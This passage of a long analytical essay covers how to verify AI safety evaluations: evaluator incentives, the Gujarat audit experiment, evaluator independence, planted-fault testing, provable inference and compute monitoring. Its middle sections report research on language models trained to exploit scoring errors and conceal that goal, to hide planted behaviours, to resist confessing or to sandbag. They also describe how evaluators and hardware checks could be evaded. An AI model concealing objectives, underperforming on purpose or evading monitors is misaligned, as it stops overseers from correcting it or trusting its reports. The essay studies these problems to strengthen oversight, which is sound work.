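| The compiler and hardware | A fault or tampering changes the verdict | Repeating the check with different tools and machines |
| The axioms | They contradict one another, so anything is provable | Using well-studied axioms, since no consistent system can prove its own consistency |
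| The statement | It does not mean what readers think it means | People who understand the subject read it closely |

When AI systems write the proofs, the biggest problem is usually the statement being proved. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) discusses a scheme that uses Lean to check a language model's reasoning. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but a language model writes the statements, so a valid proof could establish the wrong thing. In one of Yin's own studies, a verifier was right on all 42 test cases but could still fail in use, because the model it was checking gave it the wrong sub-problems.

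A statement can also leave something out. If a model claims that 2 is a solution of x² = 4, a checker can confirm this by substitution, but that does not reveal the other solution, −2. Yin argues that a checker can guarantee that nothing is missing only for properties with a precise formal definition. Claims about medicine or other open-ended subjects can at best be checked against evidence.

"This system is safe" is mostly an open-ended claim of that kind. One earlier requirement was that a model should not give an untrained person useful help in making a biological weapon. Turning this into a theorem would require defining "useful help" for every possible conversation, including those that use slang or spread the information over many innocent questions. The definition would also have to cover what the person already knows and which biological methods work, including undiscovered ones.

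An easier theorem might be that the model never outputs any phrase on a list of dangerous instructions. Even if someone could prove it, the model might give the same instructions in other words. The developer could instead define an answer as dangerous whenever a particular AI judge classifies it that way. This would make the theorem precise, but readers would then have to trust the judge.

Proofs are better suited to the ordinary software around a model. For example, engineers could try to prove that a program in a test environment cannot open a network connection or change the records of its own actions. Such a proof would not show what the model knows about biology, and it would depend on the hardware working as described. But an external evaluator could check the proof without trusting the developer or the AI model that may have written it.

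## What evaluators gain or lose by reporting faults

Very little evidence about AI systems is in a form a proof checker could accept. Readers mostly depend on evaluators who have seen things others have not, so it matters what an evaluator could lose by reporting a fault. Economists have long studied the same problem in tax and factory inspectors.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an inspector finds a fault and can either report it or pass the system anyway. A false pass gains the inspector g, which might be a bribe, a renewed contract or just a quiet life. If somebody later exposes the false pass, the inspector loses F, perhaps a fine or a reputation. With a probability p of exposure, a false pass is worth g − pF on average, so an inspector who cares only about these payoffs stays honest if

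p ≥ g/F.

If g is 1 and F is 20, an evaluator does at least as well by reporting a fault as by hiding it once the chance of exposure reaches 5 per cent. A supervisor could achieve that by repeating one test in 20, provided a repeat always reveals a false pass. If a repeat reveals a false pass only half the time, the supervisor has to repeat one test in ten.

Delay weakens the threat. For someone who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, a loss of 20 in ten years is equivalent to a loss of about 7.7 today. This raises the required chance of exposure to 13 per cent. A manager who expects to have changed jobs by then may ignore the loss altogether.

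Suppose one inspector tests the system, a supervisor checks the inspector, a director checks the supervisor, and nobody checks the director. Each gains 1 by overlooking a fault in the work below. The director faces no penalty for overlooking the supervisor's lapses, and so overlooks them. The supervisor can foresee this, and so overlooks the inspector's false passes. The inspector can foresee that too, and so passes a faulty system. This reasoning from the last decision to the first is called backward induction, and it gives the same result for 30 layers as for three.

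The collapse depends on everyone being sure that the director will give in. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is an even chance that the director is honest, and an honest director would recheck a fifth of the supervisor's work. The chance of exposure is then 10 per cent, twice what is needed to keep the supervisor honest. The supervisor can therefore have some doubt about the director's honesty and still have reason to be honest. But if even an honest director would read only the supervisor's summaries, the chance of exposure falls to zero.

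Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), raises this problem for mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good result. Somebody has to enforce those rules, and Hurwicz treated the enforcers as players in the game too, with their own interests and the option of breaking the rules. By this standard, a licensing scheme is incomplete if it works only when the licensing agency has no such interests.

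Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992), in *Notes on Bribery and the Control of Corruption*, studied officials who can bribe their way out after an inspector catches them taking a bribe. The inspector may have to do the same one level up, and so on. A simplified calculation in the same spirit gives a less bleak result than the collapsing chain. Suppose an official who faces a fine of 20 pays the inspector a bribe B instead, which saves the official 20 − B. The inspector keeps B unless a superior finds out, with probability p, and demands an equal bribe. On average the inspector gains B(1 − p). If they bargain until both gain equally,

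B = 20/(2 − p).

For small p, B is just over 10. The official's original offence, worth 1, is no longer worthwhile once pB reaches 1, at a p of about 9.5 per cent. Everybody in this endless chain is corrupt, yet it still deters at roughly half strength, because an inspector who can extort money has a reason to look for wrongdoing. Nobody in the collapsing chain has that reason. AI oversight seems closer to the collapsing chain, since a regulator that ignores a lenient evaluation avoids work and conflict, and would gain nothing by exposing it.

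### Monitors in a ring

Three monitors can check each other in a ring, so that none is at the top. A checks B, B checks C and C checks A, and an honest monitor rechecks a fifth of its neighbour's work. If all three are honest, a false pass has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, and no monitor gains by cheating. If all three are dishonest, the chance is zero, and a monitor that became honest alone would lose 1 unit of payoff and gain nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and an outsider who sees only the approvals may be unable to tell them apart.

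A large pool with random pairings is harder to corrupt than the fixed ring of three, where B is safe as soon as A stops reporting. In the pool, the chance of exposure is 20 per cent multiplied by the honest share of the monitors, so it reaches 5 per cent when a quarter of them are honest. If slightly more than a quarter would be honest whatever the others did, self-interest should lead the rest to be honest too.

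### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether auditors respond to incentives like these comes from factories in western India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator for two years. Since a court order in the 1990s, plants with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit from a private environmental auditor. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. In principle, the regulator could close a plant that polluted too much or cut off its water and electricity, and auditors who reported falsely could lose their accreditation.

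The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system and left the others under the old one. In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants choose them. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeated some of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

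Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in chimney emissions), while repeat measurements found that 59 per cent did. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more accurately under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from assigning the work to more honest firms.

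Average emissions from plants in the reformed group then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, mostly because the plants that had polluted most made cuts. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme cases, which honest audits made visible. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

The experiment changed the auditors' assignment, fee and supervision together, so it can't show how much each change contributed. In the model, random assignment and central payment reduce g, because a plant can no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's work. The repeat readings raise p. Paying auditors for accuracy, rather than for each fault they report, also avoids giving them a reason to invent faults.

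### What carries over to a small field

The main difficulty in applying this to frontier AI is that there are so few developers and evaluators.

| | Gujarat | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations under audit | 473 plants in the experiment alone | A handful of large developers |
| Can they refuse an audit? | No, the law required one | Mostly yes, until the Illinois duty begins in 2028 |
| What the auditor reports | Concentrations that have a legal limit | Judgements about risk, often with no agreed limit |
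| Repeating the measurement | A second team samples the same chimney | A second evaluator needs the developer's help |

An auditor with 100 similar clients loses 1 per cent of its income if it offends one of them, while an evaluator with four loses a quarter. So g is probably larger in AI, even when everyone involved has better intentions than the auditors in Gujarat.

Random assignment would also work less well. If a lottery each year assigned one of four evaluators to a developer, an evaluator that had just finished there would have a 76 per cent chance of returning at least once in the next five years, so it would still care about staying on good terms with the developer. The lottery's most valuable effect would be to stop the developer from refusing to have the evaluator back. The developer could still offer jobs to the evaluator's staff, or withdraw favours unrelated to the assigned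 work, such as early access to a model for research.

Repeat measurement works best in AI evaluation when the evaluator reports a number. A second team can rerun 170 software tasks and compare success rates, but it cannot easily show that the first team wrote "some concern" when "serious concern" was the honest phrase. An AI evaluator seems more likely to be tempted to soften its wording in this way than to invent a result.

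### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Its usual policy rules out such payment but allows it to accept free use of models. The $400,000 of credits it used equals about 3 per cent of the $13.6 million in contributions that CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says it received in 2024. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It could use that money to replace the credits, but not to buy access to OpenAI's internal transcripts.

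The investigators worried about discouraging future invitations, and this affected their drafting. That worry therefore matters more than the credits. Wijk and colleagues also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Because they disclosed the pressure, readers can allow for it, probably by assuming that the tone is somewhat gentler than it would otherwise have been and that the numbers are sound.

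An evaluator with no interest in money could still soften a report for a public-spirited reason. If harsh reports discourage companies from inviting investigators, outsiders will learn about fewer incidents. Refusing payment does not remove this motive, but a legal right of entry would, because the next investigation would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that neither the non-profit nor its staff will take payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for conflicts of interest. Such screening is needed, but a company that decides who is fit to assess it has a conflict of interest too. Transluce has kept the right to publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused,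 so OpenAI at least risks public criticism when it refuses.

CNBC reported that Anthropic will directly fund the work of one of its evaluators, Accenture's specialist AI business Faculty, because the work is urgent. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has a settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

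Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four new assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a sale on that scale would be worth far more to an evaluator's owners than any assessment fee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among the programme's protocols.

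Friendships between evaluators and AI company employees are harder to regulate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants, which would treat living with or dating the people under audit as a conflict. The essay goes too far in concluding that METR is no meaningful check at all. In November, METR published a finding that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which suggests that friendship has not silenced METR. But nobody can observe which findings METR would have pressed harder without these ties, and strict recusal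 rules could leave a field this small with hardly anyone qualified to do the work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who tell them where to look, and those employees have more to lose. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face incident.

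Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

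Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI rejected the claim of retaliation. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each of the three had broken policy more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared, a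 research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter to the company, including that it keep working with outside evaluators.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because METR declined to comment and OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. The accounts may overlap, since an employee whose job is to brief an evaluator could break a confidentiality rule while doing it, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against a critic. Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull away from METR. That has not happened so far, and in November the company named METR as one of its four assessors.

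The effect on the remaining staff depends on what they believe the reason was, even if they are wrong. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Suppose 20 employees know about a fault, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 88 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each employee's chance to 1 per cent, the evaluator's chance falls to 18 per cent, and making the evaluator more honest or better funded would not make up for the loss.

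### Why a licence was not enough for credit ratings

Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, told CNBC that government oversight is essential because verifiers who depend on large AI companies for revenue would otherwise be tempted to "start rubber-stamping stuff". Credit rating agencies rubber-stamped securities before the 2008 financial crisis even though they had government recognition. Banks bundled home loans into securities, chose an agency to rate them and paid for the rating. Scholl points out that if an agency hesitated to award the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

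In the model, an agency's g was a fee this month, and its F was a penalty that might come years later or never. A licence changes this only if the government is likely to withdraw it in time. In Scholl's discouraging example from accounting, the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a $745,000 fine, which a firm could treat as a cost of business.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would repeat part of this structure. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under this and similar schemes. The verifiers would report to federal overseers, which would improve on the ratings market if the overseers can recognise a bad report.

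### Changing the payoffs

Under a pooled fee, an evaluator's income would not depend on satisfying any one client. Each developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power it uses, and the fund would pay for evaluations at fixed rates. The fee has to be compulsory, because if developers could withdraw their contributions, an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the whole industry could still go out of business. The fund should also buy model access for the evaluators' other research, so that they don't rely on free credits that a developer could withdraw.

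Pooling the money achieves little if the developer still picks the evaluator, because even an evaluator on a fixed fee wants to be hired again. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to new securities, but the final law only called for a study and regulators never adopted the idea. For AI, the assigning body could draw evaluators at random from the expertise-based pool that Stein and colleagues suggest. It could also repeat some of the evaluators' tests or plant faults to find out who looks carefully. I expect this combination to come closest to what worked in Gujarat, where the reform also relied on several measures together.

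Insurance gives the party that judges the danger a financial stake in judging it correctly. AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance, under which an insurer that underestimates a developer's risks would pay for the mistake out of its own capital. The insurer would then want an accurate evaluator, even a harsh one. Hartford Steam Boiler is an old precedent. It has insured boilers since 1866 and sends its own inspectors to examine them. Boilers exploded often enough in the nineteenth century for an insurer to learn which inspections worked.

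Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes, which could cost far more than any insurer can pay. Suppose a disaster would cause $200 billion of harm and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the policy pays at most $2 billion. An extra inspection that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would save society $100 million a year on average. It would save the insurer only $1 million, so the insurer would not pay for it. Insurance should therefore work better for frequent, moderate harms, such as agents damaging a customer's systems, than for the disasters that most worry AI safety researchers.

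Protecting employees is cheaper than any of this. An opinion piece in Financial Express suggests that India's rules should protect both evaluators and employees who raise concerns in good faith. Such protection is hard to design because a company must still be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets. Requiring written reasons for a dismissal, and letting an outside arbitrator see the evidence in confidence, would have helped resolve the dispute at OpenAI whichever side was right.

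Under the new assessments, employees' freedom to speak still depends heavily on the company. NPR reports that Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee who wants to report a manager's mistake may not want the company to know about the conversation.

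California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Private evaluators are not among these recipients. Adding evaluators whom a developer has already admitted would be a modest change, since the developer has cleared them to see confidential material.

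## Checks that do not rest on another evaluator's word

Fair pay and legal protection give evaluators and employees more reason to report what they find, but they don't show outsiders that anyone looked. To show that, a chain of evaluators needs to end in a check that doesn't rely on another evaluator's opinion. Proof checkers provide one for claims that can be stated exactly. The checks below are less conclusive but apply to more of what people want to know about AI systems.

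| Check | What somebody measures | What readers must still trust | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | How many known flaws an evaluator finds | Nobody leaked the answers, and real flaws resemble the planted ones | Would this evaluator have noticed a flaw? |
| Repeat measurement | Whether a second party with its own access gets the same result | The two parties don't share a faulty method | Was the first result accurate? |
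| Cryptographic proof | Which model produced a reply | The mathematics, the checking software and the model's published fingerprint | Do customers get the model that the evaluator tested? |
| Hardware evidence | How much computing took place, and for what | The chips or sensors, and whoever installed them | Did the developer train a model it did not declare? |
| Agreed standards | The difference from an accepted reference | The reference, and every comparison leading back to it | Do two evaluators mean the same thing by a score? |
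| Outcomes | Accidents and near misses | People report them | Were earlier assessments right? |

### Paying a monitor to look

An evaluator that reports no faults may have searched for three weeks or ten minutes. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract for cases like this, where looking takes effort and only the monitor knows what it saw. The paper's 2010 working version uses the example of a restaurant where Ann hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for each mismatch, or for each night without one, he can report whichever earns the bonus without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but it doesn't give him a reason to count.

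In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

Suppose Ann plants a mismatch with probability *m*. She pays *b* if Bob finds it and *a* if he correctly reports a clean till, and counting costs him *c*. On average, Bob's choices are worth

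- (1 − *m*)*a* + *mb* − *c* if he counts and tells the truth,
- (1 − *m*)*a* if he always reports a clean till without counting,
- *mb* if he always reports a mismatch without counting.

Counting is therefore at least as good as always reporting a clean till if

*m* × *b* ≥ *c*,

and at least as good as always reporting a mismatch if (1 − *m*)*a* ≥ *c*. If a thorough search costs an AI evaluator $20,000 and one system in 20 contains a planted fault, finding one must be worth at least $400,000. With a fault in one system in four, $80,000 is enough. Part of the reward could be something other than cash, such as keeping a licence.

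Similar schemes are common. Rahman's examples include airport security managers who superimpose images of bombs on X-ray screens, and police departments that drop wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers hand them in.

A supervisor of AI evaluators would have to change one part of the contract. Bob loses his wage if he reports a real theft on a night when Ann took nothing. AI systems have faults that nobody planted, so the same rule would punish an evaluator for finding one. The supervisor should instead check each report of an unexpected fault and reward the evaluator if the fault is real. Checking a fault is usually much easier than finding it, because the evaluator can show exactly which request produced the dangerous answer.

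Rahman notes that the contract also depends on secrecy, because it fails if the worker tells the monitor what to expect. To plant a fault in a frontier model, a supervisor would probably need the developer's help, and the developer may want its evaluator to do well. The developer also shouldn't run the scheme itself, because in Rahman's model a worker who had to pay the monitor's reward would save money by not planting the fault.

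Ann knows which faults she planted, but outsiders still have to take her word for it. She could publish an encrypted list of the faults before the test and the key afterwards, so that anyone could confirm she had not changed the list to suit the results.

### How many planted faults are enough

An evaluator that misses 5 per cent of faults has a 0.95ⁿ chance of finding *n* in a row. This falls below 5 per cent at 59 faults, so an evaluator must find 59 in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than 5 per cent. If it misses one, the test needs 93 faults in total. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent takes 299 finds in a row. An evaluator that finds 18 of 20 faults has a measured success rate of 90 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

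These figures assume that each fault is a separate test. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, show what happens when it isn't. They trained eight small models to predict which stroke patients would die or become dependent on others, and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies, for example, underestimated the danger to a particular group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions from each model, audited every model three times without being told that anyone had planted flaws.

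Of the 72 audits of flawed models, 69 found the flaw, or 96 per cent. But the three audits of each model always agreed, so they amount to 24 independent results, 23 of which found the flaw. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent for the detection rate. If all 72 audits had been independent, the interval would have been about 88 to 99 per cent.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check the researchers had chosen in advance. Most of these described real but small irregularities, while 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. Anyone who scores evaluators on planted faults should therefore count false alarms too, because an evaluator that flags everything would get a perfect score for finding the planted faults.

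Liu and Yang wrote a simple program that found all 24 flaws, but they knew which three kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it. An AI evaluator that learned which kinds its supervisor usually planted could pass the supervisor's tests in the same way and still miss every other kind of flaw.

Even a careful organiser can leak the answers by accident. Before the first audit, Liu and Yang discovered that error messages from their testing tool exposed the software layer that added the flaws. They fixed this and later checked every instruction that GPT-6 Astra had sent to the tool. They found no attempts to look inside the tool in the query-only audits.

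### Hidden behaviour in language models

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. The fourth was the only team without access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data. This suggests that access matters, though one team's failure could also be due to bad luck or less skill.

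In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team examine ten models to find those that were deliberately underperforming. They explain that one team and ten models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would succeed. Games like this cannot produce a reliable success rate, because people who know the answer can't play again. Some methods looked promising after the game, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming.

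Sheshadri and colleagues got around this by using an AI agent as the investigator, since each run can start with no memory of the last. They trained versions of an existing language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to discourage confessions, which made 56 models.

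In each run, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The run succeeded if another AI model judged that any guess was correct. The investigator did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that gave the model many pieces of plain text to continue | 58.0% |
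| A helper that made the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplied the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of tests by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The investigator did best with tools that need no access to the model's internal activity. Tools that read or altered this activity raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on models trained more strongly against confessing. The tool meant to increase honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. These results do not contradict the result with human teams, because the investigator had no access to training data and may have used the tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may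 use them better.

The way the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded only 22.2 per cent of the time on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. A supervisor who tested the investigator only on the first group would rate it more than twice as highly as a supervisor who tested it only on the second.

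### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Suppose an evaluator finds 80 of 100 planted faults and 40 natural ones. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the 40 are about 80 per cent of the natural faults, so there are about 50 in total and ten remain unfound. If they are half as easy to find, there are about 100 and 60 remain. The evaluator's results would be the same in both cases.

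Sheshadri and colleagues think their planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because the training that plants them changes a small and recognisable part of a model. A behaviour that developed over months of ordinary training might be more spread out. An evaluator that misses planted behaviours will therefore probably miss natural ones too, but finding planted behaviours is weaker evidence that it would find natural ones.

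Developers could make these tests more realistic by keeping old versions of models whose faults were discovered only after release. An evaluator that had not heard about a fault could examine the old version, and the supervisor would know the answer without having planted anything. Neither method would work for catastrophic abilities, because nobody should plant them and, hopefully, no old model has them. The closest substitute is a harmless skill of similar difficulty, such as growing the safe microbe in the earlier example.

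### Measuring the same thing twice

Repeating a measurement tests one of an evaluator's results, unlike planting a fault, which tests the evaluator itself. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 97 per cent of 1,000 dangerous requests. A second party opens its own account, writes 1,000 new requests to the same specification and finds that the model refuses 91 per cent. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.5 percentage points. The developer may have tested a different version, trained the model on its own test questions or scored the answers generously. The repeat measurement doesn't show which, but readers now know that the 97 per cent figure is unreliable for the model they are using.

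The second party needs its own access, its own copy of the questions and its own scoring. In Gujarat, technical staff could return to the same chimney, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no second set of records to compare with the transcripts OpenAI gave them. If the second party only recalculates a percentage from the first party's data, it can find an arithmetic mistake but not an invented result. Yin draws a similar distinction between a reference known to be correct and a "silver" reference, which only shows that a calculation gives the same result when repeated.

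Repeating a test also cannot reveal a mistake in the method that both parties use, such as writing all the requests in English.

### Proving which model answered

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a model's developer prove mathematically which model produced a particular reply. Anthropic built it with EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it works on "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text.

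The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. It can then attach a proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the question, the reply and the proof can check, without seeing the weights, that a model with those weights produced the reply. If someone has swapped the model or changed the text, the check fails.

This would expose the problem in the earlier example, where the company tested a model in March and changed it in April, because the April model's fingerprint would differ from the one in the March report. An evaluator could also send ordinary-looking requests to the public service, keep the replies, and ask the provider to prove that 59 of them, chosen at random, came from the fingerprinted model. If the provider used another model for 5 per cent or more of its replies, this check would detect the substitution at least 95 per cent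 of the time. Checking one proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, so all 59 would take about 17 minutes.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that producing the proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. So proving every reply would be impractical for a large service, but proving one in 1,000 would add only about 7 to 10 per cent to its graphics-processor time. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) a second, while an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 with the same model.

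The FlashProve prototype isn't ready for this use. It covers at most 1,024 tokens, far less than many real conversations, and it requires the model to use whole-number arithmetic and choose its words without randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software fully matched what the whole-number version would have chosen. A provider that used FlashProve with its ordinary software could therefore fail the check without having swapped anything. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services.

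People who rely on the proofs have to trust the checking software instead of Anthropic's opinion of its models. The team used Lean to prove the method's main security properties, and one of its two verification programs has formal guarantees. The other program, which is faster, has none, though the two agreed on every test proof. Somebody also has to confirm by hand that the statements in Lean match the published method and the running code.

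Even a perfect version would prove only which model produced a given reply. The proof would be just as valid if the model were unsafe and the reply contained instructions for making a weapon. Filters outside the model could also change without changing its fingerprint. The evaluator would still have to find out whether the model is dangerous, but it could then show that its findings apply to the model customers use.

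### Accounting for computing power

A proof about one model's reply cannot reveal a second model that the developer never mentioned. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how countries could detect such models by monitoring the thousands of chips needed to train them. It describes six largely independent layers of verification.

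Three layers of verification use hardware. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. Devices attached to the network could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with what the developer declared. Sensors could measure things such as electricity use, while a separate set of trusted chips reran parts of the declared work.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours in a year, and inspectors calculate that the declared work needed 80. The other 20 could have powered a secret training run, or the declared work may have been inefficient. Inspectors also need to know how accurate their estimate is. If it could be wrong by 5 gigawatt-hours, the developer could hide roughly 400 chips running all year, assuming each uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. In a data centre ten times as large, with the same percentage error, the developer could hide roughly 4,000.

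The other three layers are whistleblowing programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. These need little or no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep it secret. They still rely on somebody's word, though that person may be an engineer who saw the undeclared training run rather than an evaluator who read about it.

Baker and colleagues believe that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. They also warn that without substantial further research, developers could probably evade the hardware layers. Chips from an untrusted supplier could give false records, for instance, and inspectors may have to replace insecure ones. The monitoring could also expose trade secrets or concentrate power in whoever runs it.

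Verifying that a developer obeyed a rule does not show that the rule prevents harm. Baker and colleagues give the example of confirming that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing. Somebody still has to work out whether models below that limit are safe, which they cannot do by improving the sensors.

### What AI evaluation could learn from weighing things

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a well-established way to end its chains of comparisons. A pharmacist's scale is accurate because a technician compared it with reference weights, which a laboratory had compared with more accurate ones, and so on back to a national measurement institute. The chain ends at the definition of the kilogram, which until 2019 was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Since then, scientists have defined the kilogram by assigning an exact value to the Planck constant.

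The kilogram is defined by agreement, so its definition cannot be wrong, but the comparisons that trace a measurement back to it can be. Each laboratory therefore states its uncertainty. If two independent steps have uncertainties of 3 and 4 milligrams, their combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²), or 5 milligrams. Handovers between AI evaluators also introduce errors, but the evaluators rarely report how large these might be.

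Yin names three places where a chain of verification can stop: a definition, an agreed standard like those in metrology, or a system that can settle a question mechanically, such as a proof checker. Yin also accepts physical measurements and the results of running a program, but not an answer from a second language model, which may share the first one's errors. AI models that applied Yin's classification agreed well with one another but only moderately with Yin, so people may also disagree about where a particular chain stops.

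AI evaluation has no unit of danger. METR's measure of how long a task takes a skilled person is one of the closest things, since everyone agrees on how long an hour is. But the result also depends on which people and tasks METR chooses. Evaluators could agree that a score below 40 per cent on some biology test counts as "low risk", but unlike the definition of a kilogram, that classification could turn out to be wrong.

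Models with planted behaviours could serve as reference samples, like the water with a known lead content that laboratories have to measure. The 56 AuditBench models are public, so many evaluators can practise on the same cases, but they could also look up the answers. A supervisor would need to keep some models secret and replace them regularly.

The Alvarado score helps doctors decide whether a patient has appendicitis by adding points for symptoms and test results. In one of Yin's examples, a fictional case with missing laboratory results, Yin's program calculated that the score could be anywhere from 3 to 8, so it did not support a definite diagnosis. A useful AI safety standard could similarly return "undetermined" when an evaluator lacked access to the unfiltered model. But doctors can trust the Alvarado score because they have compared it with the outcomes of many real patients, and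 AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes.

### Learning from accidents and near misses

In many fields, events eventually show which evaluators were wrong. An aircraft that regulators have approved may crash. A company may collapse months after its auditor approved the accounts, which gives investigators a reason to look at the auditor's work.

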